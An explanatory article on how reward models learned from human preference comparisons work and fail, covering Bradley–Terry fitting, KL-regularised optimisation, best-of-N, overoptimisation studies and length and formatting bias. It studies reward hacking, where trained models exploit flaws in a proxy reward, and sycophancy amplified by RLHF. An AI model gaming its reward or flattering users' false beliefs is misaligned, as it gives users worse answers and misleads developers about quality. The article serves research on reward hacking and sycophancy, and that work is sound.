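# The limits of reward models learned from human preferences: wrong proxies, poor transfer and competing objectives

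## What does a reward model learn, and how is it used?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward, meant to represent the answer's quality. To train it, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the network's parameters are adjusted until the picked answers mostly get the higher rewards. Developers then use the reward in place of human judgement when they train a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), because training involves far more answers than they could pay people to read. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

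*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the standard method. By 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all relied on it for their main chat models. The method is appealing because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is more helpful, and they find that much easier than writing an ideal answer. Developers could also ask annotators to score answers out of ten, but these scores tend to be poorly calibrated, and annotators agree on them less than they do on comparisons.

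### From a pair of answers to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an example from PRISM, a collection of people's judgements on answers from many language models. Two models were asked whether they knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, added that political positions can change and recommended checking a recent source. GPT-4's answer was preferred. It was more up to date, and also longer, more cautious and more polite.

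To turn choices like this into numbers, developers nearly always assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It ties the chance of preferring answer a to answer b to the difference between their rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a and b have equal rewards, the probability that people choose a is 50%. If people choose a over b 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap in reward is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. If they choose a 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 and the gap is about 2.20.

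Training looks for rewards that make the recorded choices probable. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

which is small when the chosen answer already scores well above the other and large when the order is wrong. Suppose 100 people judge one pair and 75 choose a. Each vote for a pushes the gap up with a force of 1 − σ(gap), and each vote for b pushes it down with a force of σ(gap). The two sides balance when σ(gap) is 0.75, so the gap settles at 1.10. Real data sets seldom hold a hundred votes on one pair. The network has to pool evidence across pairs that resemble each other, and what counts as resemblance depends on the features it has to work with.

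Those features come from a language model. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that converts its internal representation of the whole text into a single number. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, 4,096 of them for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Liu and colleagues note that fitting the weights is then a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Any feature that helps predict the choice can receive weight, whether or not it makes an answer better.

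Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry formula a useful approximation and no law of nature. It makes strong demands. If people prefer a to b 75% of the time and b to c 75% of the time, the two gaps add up to 2.20, and people must prefer a to c 90% of the time. If they in fact prefer c to a, no set of rewards can fit their choices. The formula also treats disagreement as noise around one underlying scale, and there is plenty of disagreement: Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77%, between annotators or between annotators and researchers. (Two people who each choose a with probability 0.75 would agree on 62.5% of such pairs, so the 75% example is not an unusually contentious one.)

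The question of whether a single number can represent a person's preferences is older than reward models. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the idea through utility theory and point out that RLHF borrowed its optimisation methods from control theory, where engineers can define success clearly. The standard justification is a 1947 theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that a single utility function can represent preferences that are complete, transitive, continuous and satisfy the independence condition. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, essentially none of these conditions holds for the people who label answers. Their preferences drift, depend on framing, are sometimes circular and have several dimensions. The fitted number can still be useful, but its meaning rests on an assumption that developers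 know is not strictly true.

### Training against the score

The language model in training is the policy, written π: for each prompt it gives every possible answer a probability. The model as it stood before reward training is the reference policy, π_ref. Developers look for the policy that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the KL penalty, named for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers that the new policy produces. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it has seen, and without the penalty the policy may produce only a few high-scoring answers. Casper and colleagues recount that early experiments without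 the penalty often produced nonsensical text.

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, and Z(x) the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Put that in place of r in the objective, and what remains for each prompt is β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its best value, zero, only when π equals π*.

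The smaller the coefficient β, the more strongly the optimal policy favours higher-scoring answers. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 1.10, as before. At β = 1 the optimal policy favours the better-scoring answer by 3 to 1, the same split as among the annotators. At β = 0.5 the odds are 9 to 1. At β = 0.1 they are 3 to the tenth power, about 59,000 to 1, so a moderate majority among annotators becomes a near-certainty in the policy. Training with algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) approaches this optimum but usually stops short of it, so these figures show the direction in which training pushes a policy rather than the behaviour of any particular model.

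Rafailov and colleagues also used the formula in reverse. If the optimal policy determines the reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt, developers can fit the policy directly to the human choices without training a separate reward network. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), still assumes that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the policy still defines a reward, β log(π/π_ref).

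Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model and needs no further training of the language model. It draws N answers from the reference policy, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest reward. A single draw has a 1% chance of landing in the top 1% of answers, as ranked by the reward model, while the best of 100 draws has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that, ignoring ties, best-of-N returns an answer with its probability under the reference policy times N · Q^(N−1), where Q is the share of reference answers that score no higher. Like reinforcement learning, best-of-N therefore reweights the reference policy towards high rewards, and raising N has much the same effect as lowering β. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of RLHF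 to text, human judges found the two methods' results similar in quality at equal average reward, although the PPO policy had moved farther from its starting point.

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, while RLHF training also depends on the size of the gaps between them, through exp(r/β). *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, yet such a model can do worse than a less accurate one in RLHF training. Judging by the formula, this could happen because almost equal scores barely change the policy, even when their order is perfect.

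Developers rely less on preference reward models than they did in 2023. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether an answer is right, and developers train on that result instead, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They also score answers against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, often with a language model as the grader. In the February 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert describes RLHF as "now just one piece of post-training" and associates preference training mainly with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, an August 2026 survey, gives the example of Seed1.5-Thinking, a ByteDance reasoning model trained with verifiers on checkable tasks and with a learned pairwise reward model on open-ended ones. DPO has not made separate reward models obsolete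 either. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) argues that they generalise better to inputs unlike the training data. Reward models are now used largely for tasks where nobody can look up the right answer, which also makes a wrong score hard to catch.

### What comparisons leave open

Even unlimited comparisons would only partly determine the reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt leaves the gaps between those answers unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy, since the normalizing term Z(x) cancels the addition. This is harmless in training, but it means that rewards can't be reliably compared across prompts. An answer that scores 7.2 on a cooking question need not be better than one that scores 3.1 on a legal question.

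The unit of reward depends on the curve assumed for the noise in people's choices. The Bradley–Terry model assumes a logistic curve, which gives a gap of 1.10 for a 75% split. A normal curve would give a gap of 0.67 for the same split. The choice of curve also changes the ratios between gaps. Going from a 75% to a 99% preference multiplies the gap by 4.2 on the logistic curve and by 3.4 on the normal one.

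*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses what different kinds of data can reveal about a reward function. Comparisons with logistic noise determine the size of reward differences. Perfectly consistent comparisons do not, because multiplying all the rewards by any positive number fits them just as well. Noisy comparisons are more informative because the frequency of people's mistakes is the only evidence of how close two answers are. The result requires unlimited data and, as Skalse and colleagues stress, depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. A gap of 1.10 could come from a large difference that tired annotators judged carelessly, or from a small one that they judged with care. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. A point of reward for helpfulness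 also need not be worth a point of reward for harmlessness, which is a problem for anyone who wants to add the two.

Comparisons can also lose the strength of a preference. Casper and colleagues imagine an evaluator who always values type A at 1, and values type B at 10 in the 40% of cases where the evaluator notices its merit and at 0 in the rest. B's average value is 4, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry fit would score A 0.41 higher than B.

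A comparison records which answer won but not why. One reward model might have learned to reward current facts and another to reward long, careful-sounding answers, and both would predict the choice between the Zuma and Ramaphosa answers. Telling the models apart requires other pairs, such as a short correct answer and a long wrong one. If the data contain few such pairs, the two models will have nearly the same loss.

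### Three failures and how others sort them

Critics of reward models usually cite three failures. The first is the wrong proxy. Thorough answers, which were also longer, tended to win in the training data, so someone who asks which day a museum is closed gets three paragraphs with headings. The second is poor transfer. A reward model trained on everyday conversation can give a high score to a fluent clause in a tenancy agreement despite a legal error, because annotators never had to spot that kind of error. The third is competing objectives. When a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a feverish child, stating a dose scores higher on helpfulness, while sending the parent to a pharmacist scores higher on caution, and there is no agreed way to weigh the two. In all three cases, training hard against the score can do damage out of proportion to the original error. At worst, this leads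 to overoptimisation, where the reward keeps rising while the quality people wanted falls.

Casper and colleagues sort the problems by whether they arise in collecting feedback, fitting the reward model, training the policy, or training the reward model and policy together. Wrong proxies fall mostly under their heading of reward misgeneralisation and hacking, although a reward for agreeing with the user can originate in the feedback, when annotators prefer answers that confirm their own views. Poor transfer falls under the same heading and also under joint training, because the policy tends to move towards answers that the reward model scores inaccurately. Casper and colleagues have no heading for competing objectives. The closest is "problem misspecification", by which they mean the assumption that a single reward function can represent a person, let alone a society. (The term more often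 describes a reward that ranks answers by something other than the intended quality.) They class misgeneralisation, hacking and the single-reward assumption as fundamental, meaning that fully solving them would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF, but they acknowledge that the line between fundamental and tractable problems is not sharp.

*Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models* (Pitis, 2023) groups the failures into three categories: model misspecification, ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralisation. Length bias and poor transfer would both fit under reward misgeneralisation, and a conflict between objectives could fit under either of the other two. Pitis describes the workshop paper as preliminary.

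Later writers have not agreed on how to classify these failures. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists six failure modes, with separate entries for overoptimisation, length hacking and distribution shift but none for conflicts between objectives. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, start from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, and from an existing division of that law into four forms. They treat each form as a candidate explanation that needs its own evidence. The division into wrong proxies, poor transfer and competing objectives is also a convenience, and the categories overlap. For example, a reward for length may do little harm while answers stay within the range that annotators saw, but once training pushes answers past that range, the wrong proxy is also a transfer problem.

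## Why does a small error in the reward become a large one in the trained model?

The optimal policy reweights the reference policy's answers by exp(r/β). The same exponential applies to every feature that carries reward, whether annotators cared about it or it just happened to accompany the answers they chose. A small error in the reward can therefore dominate the model's behaviour.

### The covariance identity

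Pick any trait of an answer, such as opening with an apology, and let g equal 1 for answers that have it and 0 for answers that don't. The average of g is then the trait's share of all answers. For a given prompt, its share under the optimal policy is

E*[g] = E_ref[g · exp(r/β)] / Z, with Z = E_ref[exp(r/β)],

where E_ref means an average over the reference policy's answers. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Subtracting the trait's original share from both sides therefore gives

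E*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)) / Z.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this identity to study models that agree with users' false beliefs, but the identity holds for any bounded trait. (The paper's β is the inverse of the KL coefficient, so a larger β there means stronger optimisation.) When the KL coefficient β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β and Z is close to 1, so the change is roughly Cov_ref(g, r)/β.

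Suppose a trait appears in 20% of answers and adds one unit to the reward, and the rest of the score varies in the same way with or without it. With a one-unit difference, 73% of people pick the answer with the trait over an otherwise equal one without it. The trait starts at odds of 1 to 4, and training multiplies those odds by exp(1/β). The covariance between the trait and the reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.16, which gives the estimates in the last column.

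| β | Odds multiplied by | Trait's share of answers | Estimate from Cov(trait, r)/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 22% | 22% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 40% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 65% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 93% | 84% |

At β = 0.25, the model shows the trait nearly every time, even though a quarter of people did not prefer it. Only the ratio of the bonus to β matters, so a much weaker preference can distort the model just as much if β is smaller. If 55% of people favour the trait, it earns a bonus of 0.2 units, and its share reaches 65% at β = 0.1 and 93% at β = 0.05.

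For a yes/no trait, the covariance with the reward is p(1 − p) times the gap in average reward, where p is the trait's original share. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification all but disappears for a trait the reference policy almost never shows, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. This holds for weak optimisation, but under strong optimisation the exponential weighting can make a rare trait common. A trait in 1% of answers with the same one-unit bonus rises to 2.7% at β = 1, 36% at β = 0.25 and 99.6% at β = 0.1.

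A trait's average reward can also mispredict whether training will make it more or less common. Suppose that answers without a trait all score 0, while 99% of the answers with it score −0.2 and the remaining 1% score 4. The trait lowers the average reward, and at β = 2 its share of answers falls from 20% to 19.5%. But its share rises to 25% at β = 1 and to 88% at β = 0.5, where the few high-scoring answers outweigh all the others. A developer who tested only the mild setting, β = 2, would conclude that training discourages the trait. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen. The cause is that the identity contains exp(r/β) rather than r.

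For best-of-N, the corresponding identity gives the change in the trait's share as N · Cov_ref(g, Q^(N−1)), where Q is the share of reference answers that score no higher. Since only the order of the scores counts, the size of the bonus can matter even less than in RLHF. If only the trait affected the score, best-of-N would return an answer with the trait whenever at least one draw had it, whether the bonus was one unit or a hundredth of one. That happens 59% of the time with 4 draws and 89% of the time with 10. In practice, many other differences between answers also affect their scores, so a very small bonus has little effect on which answer is chosen.

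The same exponential reweighting also makes good traits, such as correct dates and clear explanations, more common when the reward favors them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) likewise describes RLHF as a reweighting that improves quality when the objective is stable and the reward matches it, but can amplify the error when the reward does not match.

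### Overoptimisation

The identity also holds with the true reward in place of the trait. The true reward rises at first if it has a positive covariance with the proxy reward among the reference policy's answers, as it will for any reward model that has learned something useful. But this covariance changes during training. As 1/β increases, the true reward changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy among the current policy's answers. The true reward peaks when this covariance reaches zero and falls once it turns negative.

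Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy gives every answer the wrong score but does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly. The same paper cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

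*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of this effect, made at OpenAI with models from the GPT-3 series. Human judgements would have cost too much at the scale they needed, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels, optimised against the proxies, and measured how the gold score changed.

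They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gold score, counted from its starting value:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Here a sets how steeply the score climbs at first and b sets how quickly the errors reduce the gain; each method has its own values. (In the paper the coefficients are α and β, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls more slowly. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, this second curve can't be right near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

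Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, or a KL divergence of about 6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The formula also predicted the gold scores well when they later ran N up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Larger proxies had smaller values of b, and the decrease was smooth enough to predict the peak gold score for a reward model of a given size. More data also helped, though the trend was less smooth. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it performed better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence,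 and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

For the gold score to fall rather than just level off, the proxy's errors must get worse as optimisation raises the proxy score. Random noise alone can't cause a fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise with the same variance, and both are normally distributed. An answer with a proxy score 4 units above the mean will then, on average, have a gold score 2 units above the mean. Only half of the apparent gain is real, but the average gold score still rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range of the training data, where a rule that used to hold, such as longer answers being better, no longer does.

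The gold model is also the main weakness of the experiment. The proxies were learning to imitate another network of the same family, and the experiment left out, by design, the gap between labels and what people want. Some evidence does come from human preferences. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a set of human comparisons in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first model and used the second as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. Lambert argues that this isn't overfitting in the usual sense, because the policy does get better at what the reward model measures.

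### Measurements on newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (September 2026) repeated the design with current open models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. A 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model stood in for the human, and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters served as proxies. The data came from 1,000 prompts that people had entered on a public chatbot comparison site, with 300 pairs of answers for each. The researchers varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and measured the best gold score each proxy could achieve when choosing from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

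The best achievable gain grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A 500-fold increase, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises this quantity by only 40%, and doubling the data again would add less than 3%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (99.0% of the variation explained, against 99.2%), so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the fact that growth is slow. The pattern persisted when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to flip a third of the labels.

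They also derive a ceiling from a simplified model in which the true rewards of answers are independent and normally distributed. With a KL budget of K nats and M comparisons, and leaving aside a factor for how well comparisons carry over between prompts, the gain cannot exceed about

σ · √(2 · min(K, log M)),

where σ is the spread of the true reward. More optimisation stops paying once K passes log M, so a developer with little data should stop early. Aouad and colleagues used neither human labels nor actual policy training. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, which is the idealised optimum rather than what PPO does, and they name both gaps as work still to do.

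*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on rubric scores instead of a preference reward model, and compared those scores with a separate gold score on medical questions unlike those in training. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then declined and was still below its peak at step 600, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%. In science, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. So replacing Bradley–Terry rewards with written criteria does not eliminate the problem.

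*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a legal reasoning model got worse almost immediately. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy fell from 50% to 33%. That drop is only 14 answers on a test set of 84, but the results at the end of training leave little doubt that the model got worse. Of 320 questions, it got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and improved on only 4. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was just 0.007, too low to warn anyone of the decline. That figure may not be comparable with the totals per answer in Gao and colleagues' curves, because training software for this kind of reinforcement learning usually averages KL over tokens.

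### Why test accuracy is no guarantee

Developers normally check a reward model on comparisons held back from training, which measures how often it picks the right answer from pairs like those in the data. But optimizing for the reward moves the policy away from those answers and towards whatever scores highest, including answers whose scores are too high by mistake.

A reference policy might give a certain kind of bad answer once in a million times. If the reward model scores that kind of answer 2 units above everything else and β is 0.1, optimization multiplies its odds by exp(20), about 485 million, and it makes up 99.8% of the optimal policy's answers. A test set of 10,000 comparisons has about a 2% chance of containing even one such answer.

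In a summary of their ICML paper, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) present theorems on when a small error in the reward can lead to a bad policy. They measure a policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. A data distribution counts as safe if *every* reward model with an average error below some ε on that data leads to a policy with regret below some limit L. If the data give every possible answer some probability, a small enough ε makes them safe. But the required ε is proportional to the probability of the rarest answer, and a language model can produce so many texts that nobody could train a reward model to that precision.

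For a realistic ε, an acceptable error does not guarantee a good policy. If a bad policy's answers together make up less than ε of the data, some reward model can make that policy optimal and still have an acceptable error by being right about all other answers. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a harmful answer with every space replaced by a cat emoji, which hardly any annotator will have seen. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies with no answers in common, no data set rules out this failure. With ε at 1%, a hundred such policies are enough, because at least one of them must make up 1% or less of any data set. Another theorem extends the result to RLHF with a KL penalty, where the guarantee also fails if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives some bad answer a low enough probability.

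These worst-case theorems show that a disastrous reward model could pass the test. They don't show how likely training is to produce one, as Fluri and colleagues state. Reinforcement learning may also never find a one-in-a-million answer, since it can only reinforce answers that the policy samples. But the theorems do rule out any argument of the form "the reward model is 95% accurate, so it is safe to optimise against".

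Evidence suggests that ordinary training produces a milder version of the same problem. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained T5 language models from scratch at three sizes, five times each, changing only the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of text. From each run they made five reward models per task, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models for each size and task had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, for example, accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

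The reward models stopped being interchangeable once someone optimised against them. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different answers more than half the time, at every model size and on both summaries and dialogue. Reward models from other pretraining runs also gave the chosen answers clearly lower scores than reward models from the same run did. Training a policy with PPO increased the disagreement, particularly when the KL penalty was weak. The preference comparisons did not determine the reward for the answers that optimisation produces, so that reward depended on arbitrary differences between pretraining runs. This casts some doubt on the experiment by Bai and colleagues, whose two reward models used the same pretraining data. The second may have shared errors with the first, which would have made the problem look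 smaller than it was.

Better architectures also have not closed the gap between a reward model's accuracy and its usefulness in training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that generative reward models, which write their judgements as text, do consistently better on validation tasks when they reason before answering, but that this advantage shrinks in policy training and often becomes a disadvantage.

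### How much the KL penalty helps

Every figure in the worked example already includes the KL penalty, which is meant to prevent this kind of amplification. The penalty limits how far a policy moves but not in which direction, and a policy can move towards a common trait without going far. If 20% of answers have a trait, giving it to all answers while changing nothing else produces a KL divergence of log 5, or about 1.6 nats, roughly the same as best-of-13 sampling. A penalty weak enough to allow useful improvement will usually allow this change too.

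Gao and colleagues found that the penalty helped surprisingly little. In their runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so raising the penalty had the same effect on that score as stopping training earlier. A higher penalty increased the proxy score at a given distance, but with no measurable benefit to the gold score. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. Stopping earlier can help if a developer knows when to stop, but that requires a measure of true quality, which the reward model was supposed to supply.

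*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a case in which the KL penalty fails completely. It can arise when the reward distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme scores become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t². A policy can then raise the chance of a score above 10,000 from one in 100 million to one in a thousand. This raises its average reward by at least 10 units, with a KL divergence of only about 0.01 nats. Aiming for even rarer scores gives the same gain with less divergence, so for any target reward and any KL limit, however small, some policy meets both. If reward errors cause the heavy tail, almost all of that policy's answers can be the same as before, and the true reward does not improve. With an exponential tail, where the chance of a score above t is exp(−t), the same 10-unit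 gain requires about 10 nats, however rare the scores the policy aims for.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward grows without bound as β approaches zero. To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for answers written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed. For strings of random tokens, one model gave ambiguous results. They also searched directly for high-scoring strings, but the best one they found was so improbable under the chat model that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

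So catastrophic failure of this kind looks unlikely for those two reward models, though they are small and old. A bounded reward would rule it out. But the positive theorem requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues say this condition seems to fail in practice. It also fails in ordinary cases. A fixed bonus of one unit for a trait produces an error with almost no tail, yet at β = 0.25 over 93% of the answers have that trait.

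### Ensembles and fresh comparisons

Another proposal is to score each answer with several reward models and combine the scores, so that one model's mistake doesn't determine the result. A trait's covariance with the average of five rewards is the average of its covariances with each of them. Averaging therefore largely cancels errors in different directions, but if all five models give the trait one extra unit of reward, the average does too.

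Eisenstein and colleagues observed both outcomes. They used ensembles of five reward models to pick the best of many summaries, and a larger reward model compared the picks with the untrained policy's summaries. Summaries picked by single reward models won 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run and 90% for ensembles whose members came from five different runs. In PPO training, policies trained with ensembles from different runs also showed the least overoptimisation, although a second judge, a prompted language model not trained on the preference data, found more of it than the first.

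The remaining errors were those all five members shared. In the dialogue data, about 8% of answers contained lists, and lists were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. After training against the ensemble, about half of the answers contained them. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was factual accuracy. The members had all extrapolated in the same way, so they did not show the disagreement that people usually hope will flag unfamiliar answers. In an earlier study, Coste and colleagues were more optimistic about ensembles, but they used synthetic labels, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels for dialogue and summary quality.

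The most direct way to handle a shifting policy is to collect comparisons on the new policy's answers, retrain the reward model, and continue from there. Gao and colleagues calculated what their formula implies for this, without running the experiment. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by b·d·log k, so each doubling of the annotation effort adds the same 0.69·b·d. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports that retraining slows overoptimisation but helps less each time. Retraining is widely recommended, but good evidence for it was slow to arrive. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that the literature still lacked a systematic investigation.

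New comparisons correct the errors a reward model makes on responses unlike its training data, but they can't correct a bias in the annotators. If 73% of people favour a trait for its own sake, they will favour it again in the second round, and the new reward model will give it the same extra unit of reward.

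## Do reward models prefer longer and better-formatted answers?

Length is the most studied trait that annotators may favour and training may amplify. Critics who say that reward models have a length bias may mean that people tend to choose longer answers, that reward models favour longer answers more than people do, or that policies trained on the reward model's scores write longer answers as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence. If people choose longer answers because those answers are better, a reward model that has learned exactly that preference is not biased.

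### People choose longer answers by a modest margin

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, counted how often the longer of two answers won in three data sets. It won 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions, and 59.6% in Stack, where upvotes on technical questions decided the winner. It won 63.1% in RLCD, but there a language model wrote one answer to be better than the other, and no one chose between them. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, report 66% for OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked.

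Longer answers often contain more information, so none of these shares shows that people like length for its own sake. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare GPT-4's ordinary answers with answers it wrote when told to be detailed or concise. The detailed answers won 61.6% of the time and the concise ones 10.8%. In that experiment, people were mostly rejecting answers that left things out.

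### Reward models go further than people

The figures in *ODIN* allow a comparison on the same pairs. An ordinary reward model with 7 billion parameters was right on 86.8% of the pairs where people had chosen the longer answer, but on only 39.3% of those where they had chosen the shorter one. Ignoring ties in length, the reward model therefore picked the longer answer in

0.66 × 0.868 + 0.34 × 0.607 = 0.78

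of all pairs, against 66% for people.

Even a reward model that fit people's preferences perfectly would show some of this difference. If people choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, the correct Bradley–Terry gap is 0.41, and a reward model with that gap ranks the longer answer first every time. The reward model's 39.3% accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer is harder to justify, because it is below chance.

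Singhal and colleagues studied how reward models come to rely on length during training. They tracked the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the gap stayed near zero. In most pairs with a large gap, the longer answer scored higher, and this was also true when the model strongly favored the rejected answer. The model seems to have trouble distinguishing the better answer in most pairs, and length is an easy feature to use that predicts the chosen answer slightly more often than not.

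A reward model trained on WebGPT got only 61.5% of test pairs right, yet the correlation between length and reward among eight answers to the same prompt was 0.72. Balancing the training pairs by length removed the correlation but lowered accuracy to 52.6%, so the original model had learned very little besides length. Balancing worked better on Stack, where it also removed the correlation and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, still well above chance. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation, which was still 0.62.

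### Changing one trait at a time

These correlations can't separate length from the content that comes with it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to do so by rewriting answers so that only one trait changed. They studied length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones) and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each trait, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add the trait, and then rewrote that version to remove it. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the two rewrites and left out the original, so that any quirks of GPT-4o's rewriting would affect both.

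Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the same pairs. The paper reports how often the reward models favoured the version with the trait, and how often they disagreed with the human majority. It calls the second measure miscalibration, though it is only a rate of disagreement. Choosing at random would give a rate of 50%.

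The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people liked it about as much, and reward models and people disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon. For sycophancy, they disagreed on about 41% of pairs, although the reward models chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did.

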